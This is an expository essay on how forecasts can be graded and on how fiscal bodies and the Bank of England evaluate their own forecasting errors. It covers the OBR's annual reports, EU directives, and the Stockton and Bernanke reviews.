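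Comparing forecasters who faced the same shock also helps. Between 2015 and 2025, the Bank was about as accurate on inflation as the average of outside forecasters. This makes it less likely that the Bank was unusually bad at forecasting, although the Bank and the outside forecasters may all have made the same mistake.

Forecasters can't know when a shock will come, but they know that shocks happen, and their ranges should allow for them. Suppose an institution publishes a 90% range for inflation every year for 20 years. About two outcomes should fall outside their ranges. If six do, the ranges were probably too narrow, because six or more misses would happen only about 1% of the time if the ranges were right and the years independent. The institution may blame each miss on a different surprise, but a 90% range should already allow for most surprises.

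The Bank has long drawn ranges around its forecasts, in fan charts, but in its 2026 report it evaluated only the central figures. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) examined the fan charts and found the ranges for inflation relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so.

### The warning prevented the event

A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in a way that makes it false. Suppose a central bank forecasts 5% inflation if it keeps its interest rate at 2%. In response, it raises the rate to 4%, and inflation comes in at 3%. The forecast was 2 points too high, but it may still have fully served its purpose of helping the bank set the rate.

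Rerunning the forecast with the actual interest rate helps here too. If each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point in the bank's model, the new forecast is 4%, which leaves an error of 1 point. We can't tell from one episode whether the original warning was a point too high or the rate rise worked twice as well as the bank assumed.

The bank can learn more from many episodes, because it can check its assumed response against them. Kanngiesser and Willems, in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, used the errors in forecasts since 2011 to test the economic relationships behind them. They found that the forecasts tended to underestimate how much real wage growth raises inflation. Their results also suggest that interest rates may have worked through people's inflation expectations more than the forecasts assumed. The Bank of England cautions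 that such tests are highly sensitive to the choice of period and may reflect some third factor. Even with these limits, the estimates are better than an untested assumption.

The bank's warning can also be checked against early signs. Interest rates take time to affect prices, so a rate rise has little effect on inflation in the first few months. If the bank expected import costs and wages to push inflation up, they should start rising before the higher rate can have much effect. If they don't, the warning was probably wrong.

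Evaluators can also learn from places that received the same warning and did less about it. Howerton and Lessler simulated an epidemic in 50 places, with projections of its size if 30% or 50% of people were vaccinated. Actual coverage was between the two. When they compared each outcome with the projection for the nearest scenario, they got a biased picture of the models' errors. They got a more accurate one when they used the differences between places to estimate what would have happened at exactly 30% and 50%, and compared the projections with those estimates.

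However, the simulation assigned each place's vaccination coverage at random. In reality, people may rush to get vaccinated where the outbreak looks worst, which would make vaccination seem less effective than it is. Evaluators would have to correct for that and may not know how.

If nobody acted on a warning, the forecast can be graded without adjusting for the warning's effect. An institution that says it prevented a disaster should be able to name the action that prevented it and say roughly how much difference it expected that action to make. Otherwise it could predict a recession every year and claim to have prevented one whenever none occurred.

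### The event is too rare

Suppose an agency says a dam has a 1% chance of failing next year, and a critic says 10%. If the dam holds, the evidence favors the agency by only 1.1 to 1, because the agency gave that outcome a 99% chance and the critic gave it 90%. If the dam fails, the evidence favors the critic by 10 to 1. That is substantial, but the agency could still have been right, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

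After 30 years without a failure, the evidence favors the agency over this critic by about 17 to 1. But it favors another critic, who said 0.1% all along, over the agency by only 1.3 to 1. A long record without failures can show that a risk was greatly exaggerated, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two small risks, even when one is ten times as large as the other. As a rule of thumb, n independent trials without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3/n. Ruling out a risk above 1% takes about 300 such trials, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. The same limit applies to an AI system's accident-free record.

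Pooling forecasts makes them much easier to grade, even without knowing which individual forecasts were wrong. If the agency has given a 1% chance of failure 500 times, for different dams and years, about five failures should have followed. If there were 15, the agency almost certainly underestimated the risk. The chance of seeing that many would be less than one in a thousand if the forecasts were right and the failures were independent.

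The main weakness of a large set of forecasts is usually that the outcomes aren't independent. One storm can break several dams, and one financial crisis can ruin hundreds of banks, so 500 forecasts may provide much less information than 500 independent ones would. If a country has a 10% chance of a financial crisis each year, it would take about a century to observe ten crises. Fifty such countries would have about ten in two years, but crises spread across borders, so those ten wouldn't all be independent.

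A short record can also favor forecasters who underestimate rare events. In a year without a dam failure, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score of 0. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar weakness in scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. When few or no such outcomes occur, the forecaster who thought them least likely gets the best score. Anyone who publishes a score for rare events should therefore also publish how many of them occurred.

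### People only check after disasters

Forecasters have good reason to complain that the public ignores them until something terrible happens. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning people about the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 in L'Aquila. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues call the problem that such attention creates the forecaster's dilemma. If people look at forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy.

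They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible forecast each time. Another, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all the outcomes, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. But for only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster.

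Real forecasts gave strange results too. The researchers compared four models of US inflation and economic growth from 1985 to 2011. When judged only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

The remedy is to use every case and group the cases by what the forecaster said. Suppose that over 100 years a careful forecaster gives a 5% chance of a financial crisis in 80 of them and a 30% chance in the other 20. An alarmist says 90% every year. There are ten crises:

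| Forecast | Years | Crises | Share with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster: 5% | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Careful forecaster: 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Alarmist: 90% | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A journalist who looks only at the ten crisis years will find that the alarmist gave an average probability of 90% and the careful forecaster 20%. The table shows that the careful forecaster was perfectly calibrated and that the alarmist exaggerated the risk ninefold. Over the whole century, the careful forecaster's Brier score is 0.08 and the alarmist's is 0.73.

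*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses a supermarket to explain why grouping forecasts by outcome is misleading. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because a forecast of average sales can't be below zero and is above zero for any product that might sell. The day's best sellers will mostly have forecasts that were too low, because many of them had an unusually good day. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show both patterns. So a forecaster who missed a disaster can fairly object to being judged on that disaster alone, but the objection is an argument for grading the other years as well.

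### The data were revised

Because data are revised, a forecast can look good at first and bad three years later. The Bank of England measured this effect on its forecasts since August 2021. Its estimates of annual growth in the current quarter had no bias when compared with the earliest data, but were 0.9 percentage points too low on average when compared with mature data, generally from three years later. However, the revisions slightly reduced the typical error in growth forecasts made a year ahead.

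The Bank prefers mature data because they give a more complete picture of the economy, but the first release is a better test of whether a forecaster predicted the figure people would soon be using. An institution can publish both grades or choose one in advance. Some figures aren't revised at all, including Britain's consumer price inflation. Since that is the figure the Bank has to control, it can't cite revisions as a reason not to grade its inflation forecasts.

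### Which defenses limit grading

Policy changes and data revisions rarely prevent grading, though accounting for a policy change usually requires a model or good records. A shock can excuse one bad forecast, but not ranges that are too narrow year after year. The forecaster's dilemma limits what anyone can learn from a disaster, but grading the complete record avoids this problem.

Rarity is a real limit on grading when an institution has made only a handful of comparable forecasts. A forecaster who has given a 1% chance three times may have to wait decades for a meaningful grade, whatever the scoring rule. Prevention is also a real limit when everyone acted on the same warning and nobody knows how well the action worked. Similarly, if a company cancels a product because of a poor sales forecast, nobody will find out how it would have sold. In such cases outsiders can still examine the evidence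 and reasoning behind the forecast, but they can't say how accurate it was.

Howerton and Lessler recommend writing the evaluation plan when designing the scenarios, partly so that nobody can use later choices to make the results look better. They accept that some useful scenarios will be impossible to evaluate. An institution that expects this can say so when it publishes the forecast, before it knows whether it will want an excuse for not grading it.

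## A duty in law to report errors: fiscal forecasters

A law can take away a forecaster's choice about whether to grade its forecasts. Britain and the European Union have such laws for budget forecasts. The EU passed its law partly because governments' forecasts had been too optimistic in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Why finance ministries lean toward optimism

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and the government collects 40% of that in taxes. If the finance ministry overestimates growth by one percentage point a year for three years, it will expect about $12 billion too much revenue in the third year, or 1.2% of output. A minister can spend that money in the budget, or promise to meet a deficit target, without raising taxes, and the shortfall appears later, perhaps under a different minister.

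In "Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications" (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with the actual results. On average, governments expected a better budget balance than they got, by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger in booms. It was also larger in countries subject to the euro area's deficit limit, probably because the limit gives ministries another reason to forecast small deficits.

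Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in 2013 that euro area governments made especially optimistic forecasts when their deficits were already above the limit of 3% of GDP. The bias was smaller where an independent institution provided the forecasts. But countries that use independent forecasters may already be more careful with their budgets, so independence may explain only part of the difference.

The bias seems to have reversed for a while. According to the European Commission's *Review of the suitability of the Council Directive 2011/85/EU* (2020), EU governments had overestimated their budget balances by an average of 0.4% of GDP, but underestimated them by 0.3% to 0.4% from 2015 to 2017. By then, euro area countries had to have an independent body produce or endorse the economic forecasts behind their budgets. The Commission warns against giving the new rules too much credit, because only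 a few years had passed and policymakers tend to forecast cautiously in bad times. Frankel's finding about booms also suggests that a fair test of the rules would have to include a boom.

### Britain's annual report on its own errors

In 2010 the British government gave the job of making its official forecasts to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). A 2011 act requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past economic and fiscal forecasts at least once a year. In its June 2026 report, the OBR graded its forecasts for the financial year 2024-25, which ended in March 2025. In March 2024 it had forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in that financial year, but the government borrowed £152 billion.

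Nearly all of the £65 billion gap came from higher spending. The OBR splits the errors in spending and in receipts by cause, in much the same way as the oil tax example in the previous section. It does this separately for each side of the budget, but subtracting receipts from spending gives the effect on borrowing. In this table, a positive number means that the outturn was higher than the forecast:

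| Cause (£ billion) | Spending | Receipts | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy announced after the forecast | +26.0 | +1.3 | +24.7 |
| The economy | +17.8 | +19.5 | −1.7 |
| Changes in what counts as public sector | +1.2 | −0.9 | +2.1 |
| Remaining "fiscal forecasting differences" | +19.4 | −20.4 | +39.8 |
| Total (parts don't add exactly because of rounding) | +64.2 | −0.4 | +64.7 |

The OBR says in its summary that unexpected shocks explain a large portion of its errors. That is true of spending, because inflation and interest rates raised the cost of government debt. But inflation also raised wages, and therefore tax receipts, so the two effects on borrowing roughly cancelled out. Later policy decisions explain about 40% of the gap in borrowing, and the remaining forecasting differences explain about 60%, or £40 billion. For the March 2023 forecast, the same calculation gives a similar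 remainder, £39 billion. The OBR could reply that policy was an indirect effect of the shock, because governments raised spending partly in response to inflation, but that would still leave the £40 billion of forecasting differences.

The receipts forecast was wrong by only £0.4 billion, out of more than £1,100 billion, because two larger errors nearly cancelled out. The economy was stronger than expected, which added about £20 billion, but the tax forecasts were about £20 billion too high given how the economy actually performed. A reader who saw only the total would have concluded that the tax models worked well.

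The remainder includes some errors that the OBR clearly should answer for. It overestimated corporation tax by £9 billion, mostly among small companies, for reasons other than the economy and policy. For the second year in a row, it also expected government departments to leave more of their investment budgets unspent than they did. Other parts are less clearly its fault, such as its underestimate of local government spending, which arose partly because the official data later changed a great deal.

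The policy category also needs careful interpretation. The OBR has to assume that the government will do what it has announced, so it isn't to blame when a new government spends more. But much of the extra spending in October 2024 went to pressures that already existed. The OBR investigated this separately and recommended changes to the information the Treasury gives it about spending risks.

Even an independent forecaster with no political motive can publish figures that are too optimistic year after year. The finance ministry no longer chooses the growth forecast, but the government still chooses the policies on which the forecast depends. It can announce a tax rise for next year and cancel it when next year comes. Repeated freezes in fuel duty, for example, lowered receipts below what the OBR had forecast, and the freeze announced in March 2024 cost £3 billion in 2024-25.

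The OBR also compares itself with the average of outside forecasters. Its forecast of borrowing one year ahead, as a share of GDP, was too low by 2.2 percentage points, and the outside average was too low by 1.8. The outside forecasters did much better on inflation two years ahead. They expected 2.4% for 2024 and the OBR expected 0.9%, while actual inflation was 2.5%. The OBR suggests that forecasters may have assumed different energy prices, because those prices were moving quickly in early 2023. This is plausible but hard to check, because few outside forecasters publish the energy prices they assumed.

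### Choosing which forecast to grade

The act doesn't specify which forecasts the OBR must assess, or by what measure. The June 2026 report covers forecasts from one, two and five years earlier. The official forecast from five years earlier, published in March 2020 shortly before Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown, put borrowing in 2024-25 at about £58 billion. The OBR instead focuses on its July 2020 central scenario, which put borrowing at £116 billion. This reduces the error from about £94 billion to £36 billion.

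The OBR gives a reasonable explanation. It made the March forecast before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic, so grading it would mostly show that the OBR had not foreseen the pandemic. It also discloses that the July scenario wasn't an official forecast and gives the March figures in supplementary tables.

Still, the choice of the July scenario means the main report leaves out the only five-year comparison that shows how much of the error came from the OBR's own forecasting. The scenario's borrowing figure was fairly close only because spending was £216 billion higher than projected and receipts were £180 billion higher. The OBR says so, but it lacks the tools to split the scenario's errors into those due to policy, the economy and its own forecasting. It has done this for the March forecast, in the supplementary material.

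The scenario also had an advantage in the comparison with outside forecasters. Their forecasts date from May 2020, so the OBR had two more months of information during a fast-moving pandemic. The scenario's borrowing error was 1.2% of GDP, and the outside forecasters' error was 2.1%.

The July report also contained a better and a worse scenario. Output stayed within the range they covered, which the OBR counts in their favor. But inflation, which caused much of the later trouble, followed the same path in all three scenarios. They allowed for prices to rise by 7.7% over five years, and prices rose by 23.8%.

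The OBR could have avoided the problem by printing both sets of results side by side. A rule requiring this every time would be even better, because the forecaster could no longer choose what to print after seeing the outcome.

### Grading a disputed assumption

The other choice concerns fiscal multipliers, which measure how much economic output changes when the government spends or taxes more. The OBR starts from a published table, in which an extra £10 billion of public investment adds £10 billion to output in the first year, £8.3 billion in the second and £4.3 billion in the third, with the effect falling to zero by the sixth. The same amount of day-to-day spending on public services adds £4.5 billion in the first year. The OBR then adjusts these figures for the state of the economy. Its multipliers include only the effect on demand, and it separately estimates how policy changes the amount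 the economy can produce.

A low multiplier makes public spending look expensive, because debt rises by more than output does. *Forecasting a better future* (2025), by the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, criticizes the OBR's assumptions as rigid and says they undervalue public investment. The foundation had argued in an earlier paper that the OBR may be an obstacle to reviving public services. The OBR had faced a similar complaint about the spending cuts of 2010. It found limited evidence that its multipliers had been too low, although the International Monetary Fund found that forecasters had underestimated multipliers in that period.

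The OBR committed in March 2025 to review its multipliers, according to a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility*. In June 2026 the OBR published a first test, using the budget of October 2024. That budget raised planned spending for 2025-26 by £60 billion and taxes by £25 billion. The OBR expected this to add about 0.6% to output, after reducing the usual effect because the economy was already close to capacity. It forecast growth of 2% in 2025, but the economy grew by 1.4%. The Spectator Australia noted that growth was about what the OBR had expected before adding the budget's effect. The OBR concluded that its multipliers were unlikely to have been too low.

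The evidence points weakly in that direction. Suppose a critic thinks the budget added 0.3 percentage points more to growth than the OBR assumed. The critic's forecast would then have been 2.3%, too high by 0.9 points, while the OBR's was too high by 0.6. Suppose also that errors in the rest of the growth forecast follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The outturn is then 1.9 times as likely under the OBR's assumption as under the critic's, which would hardly change a firm view. American tariffs, higher energy prices or a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, all of which the OBR mentions, could have reduced growth whatever the multiplier was.

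A single year also can't test the other half of the complaint, that the OBR lets the effect fade too quickly. The table's values for later years matter most to anyone who wants the government to build railways or power grids, and evidence on them won't be available until the end of the decade. The OBR calls its analysis preliminary and promises to return to the question. Its reasons for testing the October 2024 forecast are sensible, since shocks dominated 2020 to 2023 and earlier reports cover the years before that. But the OBR was a party to the dispute, and it chose the episode, designed the test and judged the result. An outside economist might have reached the same conclusion, and critics would have had more reason to accept it.

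### Errors that continue after the report

In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the OBR had made large systematic errors since 2010. They say these errors follow unexpected shifts in the economy. For example, if productivity growth falls permanently from 2% to 0.5% and a forecaster's model keeps expecting a return to 2%, every forecast will be about 1.5 points too high until somebody changes the model. Their method corrects forecasts after such a shift, and they report that it would have improved on the OBR's productivity forecasts. They add that forecasters can apply it quickly, even when the main forecasting system is hard to update.

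A critic in the New Statesman (2025) made the same point with the example of an archer who keeps missing the apple on the same side and needs to adjust his aim. He was mainly arguing for higher estimates of how much public spending raises growth. A forecaster could underestimate both borrowing and the benefits of investment, and correcting one error would not correct the other.

The annual reports have led to some corrections. After energy prices rose in 2022, the OBR assumed that the effect on other prices would add 25% to the direct effect on inflation. In its evaluation the following year, it estimated that the figure was closer to 50%, and it changed its models. The June 2026 report also identifies a small but persistent tendency to underestimate receipts from a tax on insurance premiums. But the OBR has been slow to improve on the larger problem of forecasting inflation. Inflation in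 2024-25 was still 0.8 percentage points higher than it forecast in March 2024, five months after its evaluation of the energy shock.

The format of the reports may be part of the reason, since each one concentrates on a single year and a bias is easier to recognize over many years. The OBR puts its average errors in an online annex, and in 2023 it published a fuller study of its record since 2010.

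A former member of the OBR told the UK Parliament that the yearly report was a reason to trust the institution, because the report spends about 60 pages on the OBR's own mistakes. The government also seems content to rely on the report. In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of the OBR's accuracy. In *Office for Budget Responsibility*, the Treasury minister, Livermore (2026), gave no assessment and referred to the OBR's own report. The main user of the forecasts has therefore left the forecaster to grade itself, as one would expect from Hanson's account of forecast users.

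### The US Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office has evaluated its forecasts for decades without a legal duty like the OBR's. It regularly compares its economic forecasts with those of the White House and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. It has generally found errors of similar size in all three, and turning points such as recessions have been a major source of those errors. As with the Bank of England, such a comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the forecasters made.

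CBO also grades its budget projections. Its January 2025 deficit projection was off by $101 billion, or about 0.3% of US GDP. The OBR's error for 2024-25 was about 1.4% of UK GDP, even excluding the effect of later policy decisions. The smaller error doesn't show that CBO forecasts better, because CBO made its projection nearly four months into the financial year, while the OBR made its forecast before the year began.

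CBO's record shows that an institution can grade itself regularly by custom. But CBO has more reason than most to show that its numbers are sound, because Congress wants independent figures and the White House publishes rival ones. A finance ministry without a rival has less reason to start grading itself, and a new minister could quietly end the custom.

### The European duty

A 2011 EU directive requires member states to carry out regular, unbiased and comprehensive evaluations of the economic and budget forecasts used in fiscal planning, and to publish the results. If an evaluation finds a significant bias in the economic forecasts over at least four years in a row, the government must act on it and say publicly what it is doing.

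According to the European Commission, fewer than half of the member states had published any evaluation of their past forecasts eight years after the directive took effect. In about a quarter, the national law was in place but the first report hadn't appeared. In slightly fewer, the law was still missing or incomplete. The Commission thinks many governments had misunderstood their legal duty to evaluate past forecasts. When it asked about these evaluations, many finance ministries and fiscal institutions cited their checks on whether new forecasts were plausible.

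The Commission may have been slow to notice. The European Court of Auditors' *EU fiscal governance* summarizes an audit that found the Commission had limited knowledge of whether countries were applying the budget rules properly.

Among the countries that published evaluations, only Spain found a significant bias. Its independent fiscal authority reported large errors in the government's forecasts of growth in public consumption for 2013 to 2016. The government admitted the bias in a public letter but pointed out that the errors had been shrinking. The evaluation led directly to a limit on future forecasts, which is rare. The government promised that whenever its forecast differed from the consensus of other forecasters by more than 25%, it would bring the forecast back within that range. If the consensus was 2%, for example, the government could forecast anything from 1.5% to 2.5%.

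The lack of other cases is hard to interpret. Denmark, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia let their finance ministries evaluate themselves, and a ministry has little reason to find that it is biased. But independent evaluators in countries such as Austria and Finland didn't find a significant bias either. The four-year test is also weak, because an unbiased forecaster whose errors are independent has a one in eight chance of making all four errors in the same direction. About three of the EU's 27 members would show such a run by luck. Evaluators therefore have to consider the size of the errors too, but the directive doesn't say how large a bias must be to count as significant.

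In 2024 the EU tightened the rule. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265* (2024) requires the evaluation to be done by an independent body, or one with functional autonomy from the fiscal authorities, other than the institution that made the forecast. Forecasters must also take the results into account in later forecasts. In 2020 the Commission had praised the OBR's reports as good practice, but an EU country that copied the British arrangement today would break this rule, because the OBR evaluates its own forecasts. The European Commission's *Interim Progress Report on the implementation of Council Directive 2024/1265/EU* (2025) describes a Czech plan to move the evaluation from the finance ministry to a separate forecasting committee, starting in 2026.

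The directive's new rule stops institutions that produce forecasts from grading their own work, but an institution that endorsed a forecast may still grade it. If the forecast was badly wrong, that institution would have to admit that its endorsement was wrong too. The European Commission's *Report on the capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions* (2025) counts 14 institutions that endorse the economic forecasts behind their governments' budgets and five others that produce them.

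Many of these institutions are also small. The median one has 6.5 staff, about four of them economists or legal experts. They can easily compare a few forecasts with outturns, but splitting the errors by cause, as the OBR does, requires access to the ministry's models and people who can run them.

Member states had until the end of 2025 to write the new rules into national law. Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* (2025) found that, as of May 2024, virtually all of them still had work to do on some of the provisions about fiscal institutions. In April 2025 Belgium could not give the Commission a timetable, and Czechia was waiting for an election. By February 2026 the Commission had started checking national laws, according to its *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026). Under the old directive, about a quarter of member states had passed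 a law but still published no evaluation.

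## Reviews called after failure: central banks

British law requires the OBR to grade its forecasts every year, but it doesn't explicitly require the Bank of England to make any. The Bank publishes forecasts anyway, because it needs them to set interest rates. Three large reviews examined its forecasting in 2012, 2015 and 2024, two of them after years in which it had badly underestimated inflation.

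A central bank has more influence than most forecasters over what it forecasts. The Bank of England has to keep inflation close to 2%. A change in its interest rate can take up to two years to affect prices, so the Bank sets the rate based on its inflation forecast. If its forecast for two years ahead were 3%, it would normally raise the rate until the forecast fell to about 2%. A forecast of 2% therefore partly reflects what the Bank intends to bring about. If inflation turns out to be 5%, the Bank may have misjudged the economy, set the wrong interest rate or met a shock that nobody could have foreseen.

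### Does admitting error weaken a central bank?

The Bank also needs people to believe its forecasts. Suppose companies and workers form their expectations from the Bank's forecast and last year's inflation:

expected inflation = w × forecast + (1 − w) × last year's inflation

Here w measures how much people trust the Bank. If inflation was 6% last year and the Bank forecasts 2%, they expect 2.8% when w is 0.8 and 4.4% when w is 0.4. People who expect 4.4% will ask for larger pay rises and set higher prices, so the Bank will need a higher interest rate to bring inflation down.

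The argument for keeping quiet is that a bank lowers w when it advertises its mistakes. People may also start adjusting its forecasts themselves. If the Bank announces that its forecasts have been 2 percentage points too low on average, some people will take its next forecast of 2% to mean 4%. The press may also describe the mistakes more harshly than the Bank does. In January 2026 the Bank wrote that some of its inflation and wage forecasts had "proved repeatedly too low", and Eastern Eye ran the headline *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*.

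But inflation figures come out every month, so people can see the Bank's errors even if it stays silent about the reasons. Suppose a sound model would forecast too low half the time and a faulty one 90% of the time, and people start out thinking the Bank's model is equally likely to be either. After four low forecasts in a row, the odds are more than 10 to 1 that the model is faulty. If the Bank can show that an unforeseeable rise in energy prices would have caused three of those errors under either model, only one error counts as evidence, and the odds fall to 1.8 to 1. An explanation can therefore protect the Bank's influence better than silence, if people believe it.

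Central banks may have good reason not to grade themselves. In his speech *Forecast errors*, Broadbent (2013), then a member of the committee that sets Britain's interest rates, admitted that a forecaster who has made a real mistake may be tempted to blame something else, especially on technical matters that outsiders can't check. Outsiders know this, so they distrust even honest explanations. An independent reviewer can help.

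During an inflation surge, it is reasonable to fear that people will add 2 points to the Bank's forecasts, but the best response is to correct the next forecast. This may be awkward, because if the Bank forecast 4% inflation two years ahead, people would ask why it wasn't raising interest rates further. But a central bank that leaves a known bias in place to avoid that question is setting interest rates using a forecast it has reason to doubt.

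### The Stockton review

In 2012, members of parliament were pressing for an inquiry into the Bank of England, which was preparing to take on large new powers over the financial system. The Bank's governing body, the Court, commissioned three reviews. One, by David Stockton, a former research director at the US Federal Reserve, examined the Bank's forecasts.

Stockton found that the Bank's forecasts had become noticeably worse since the financial crisis and were slightly worse than those of outside forecasters. The Bank had repeatedly overestimated growth and underestimated inflation. For example, City AM's *Bank told forecasts are flawed* reports that the Bank expected inflation to fall below 1% by 2010, while most other economists expected nearly 2%. Inflation reached 3.5% in January 2010.

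He broadly accepted the Bank's explanations but thought they might not account for errors that lasted so long. He warned that its standard list of reasons could become a "catechism of forecast errors". According to Investment Week's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*, he also criticized the committee for not analyzing its errors systematically and quantitatively.

Stockton offered 21 options for improvement. The Bank of England turned down four and accepted or agreed to consider the rest. It promised to evaluate its forecasts more fully, starting in August 2013. One of the options it turned down was a separate staff forecast, which Stockton wanted the committee to see before each quarterly report. The Bank said that two forecasts risked confusing the public. But a separate forecast would have let evaluators see whether the committee's changes made the staff's forecast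 better or worse.

In his speech a few months after the review, Broadbent argued that people are too quick to see an error as somebody's mistake, and he used a simulation to show how long it takes to recognize a bad forecaster. The simulated outcome depends on a known cause and on random noise. One forecaster knows exactly how strong the cause is, and the other thinks it is twice as strong as it is. When the cause and the noise are equally large, the worse forecaster comes closer to the outcome about one time in three. When the noise is twice as large, this happens more than 40% of the time, and it takes about 30 forecasts to have a good chance of telling the two apart. Broadbent thought that forecasts of British growth a year ahead were close to the noisier case.

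This is a sound warning against ranking forecasters after a few years, but it doesn't address Stockton's main criticism, which was that the errors kept going in the same direction. The simulation assumes that neither forecaster is biased, and Broadbent notes in the speech that a persistent bias would show up more quickly.

The Bank of England did follow up with its own analysis, *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010*, which compared its August 2010 forecasts with three years of outcomes and used staff models to estimate how much each development had contributed to the errors.

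### The 2015 evaluation

In September 2014 the Bank of England set up an Independent Evaluation Office, and the Bank's Court asked the office for a better way to judge the forecasts. The office's staff work inside the Bank but report directly to the chairman of the Court. The Bank says this strengthens accountability without compromising independent policymaking. The office had access to a wide range of unpublished data, and a professor at Warwick Business School reviewed its methods.

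The resulting review, the Bank of England's *Evaluating forecast performance* (2015), covered 11 economic variables from 1997 to 2014 and compared the Bank's forecasts with those of private forecasters and other central banks. It found no statistically significant bias in the inflation or British growth forecasts. But forecasts made two years ahead varied too little. Growth forecasts clustered around 3%, the average before the crisis, and inflation forecasts around the target or just below it. A central bank should forecast inflation near its target if it expects its policy to work, so the growth forecasts are probably the clearer sign of a problem.

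The unemployment forecasts did worst. They were typically too high, and over the whole period a simple statistical rule was more accurate. However, neither the bias nor the rule's advantage was statistically significant once the office left out the first few years. The wage growth forecasts were also too high. The office recommended that the Bank learn more systematically from the past and regularly report its forecast performance to the Court.

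In September 2018 the office checked what had happened to its recommendations. The Bank of England said that all of them had been adopted, but their effect was unclear. Formal meetings at which outside academics were meant to challenge the committee had lapsed for a couple of years.

In forecasts made from 2015 to 2019, the Bank still overestimated the unemployment rate, by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 0.8 two years ahead and 1.0 three years ahead. Adopting the recommendations therefore did not get rid of the bias. But the Bank was more accurate than outside forecasters at predicting unemployment one year ahead in those years, so the reforms may have helped even if something else made unemployment hard to predict.

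### Bernanke's review

UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Economics Observatory judged that interest rate policy had been "well behind the curve". In July 2023 the Bank of England's Court announced a review by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), came out in April 2024.

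Bernanke had unusually good access to the Bank. He and his colleagues conducted about 60 interviews and surveyed staff. He and his assistant spent three weeks there before the November 2023 interest rate decision, and Bernanke received special permission to watch the committee make it. The evaluation office helped him compare the Bank with six other central banks.

The table gives the root mean squared error of inflation forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives more weight to large errors than the mean absolute error does. Errors of 1 and 7, for example, have a mean absolute error of 4 and a root mean squared error of 5. Bernanke left the Federal Reserve out of this comparison because it publishes forecasts on a different schedule.

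| Forecaster | 2015–19 | 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

Bernanke concluded that there was little reason to single out the Bank for criticism. The comparison between countries is rough, because the rise in gas prices hit Britain harder than some of the others. The comparison with outside forecasters of British inflation is fairer, and their one-year-ahead errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. Bernanke acknowledged that the Bank and these forecasters could all have shared the same faults.

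He was much more critical of the Bank's tools. Key software was out of date, staff often had to transfer results between models by hand, and the main economic model had significant shortcomings. After years of makeshift fixes, the system made it hard to use past errors to improve the models. Staff also built each forecast by making small changes to the previous one, which could make them slower to recognize that the economy had changed. An institution may therefore fail to learn from its record because it lacks the tools, even when its leaders want to know how they did.

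Three of Bernanke's 12 recommendations directly concern learning from past errors:

- Recommendation 5 would make staff responsible for identifying large errors and their causes, especially errors that outside assumptions such as energy prices don't explain. Staff and committee members would then discuss whether to change the models.
- Recommendation 7 asks for regular alternative scenarios, partly so that staff can separate errors caused by assumptions from errors caused by judgment.
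- Recommendation 11 suggests that the Bank's quarterly report could include its record of errors and any steps taken to correct their causes.

Recommendation 11 would also abolish the fan charts, which Bernanke thought had weak foundations and got little public attention. Replacing their numerical ranges with a verbal discussion of risks would make the Bank's forecasts harder to grade, because nobody could repeat the test that the evaluation office ran on the charts in 2015. The office found that, particularly since 2007, the charts may have understated the chance of very high inflation.

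### What critics thought was missing

Before Bernanke reported, Cebr's *Bank of England review into forecast failings must focus on the people* (2023) objected that the review would look at models and processes instead of the people who used them. Bernanke did examine staff careers, and found that staff who worked on forecasts had spent only about three years in their jobs on average. But he didn't judge whether the committee had set the right interest rates. He compared its decisions with those of other central banks only as an illustration.

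In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank. The responses ranged from Peter Westaway's "Could do better…but it's not easy!" to Robert Wood's description of the review as "a huge missed opportunity".

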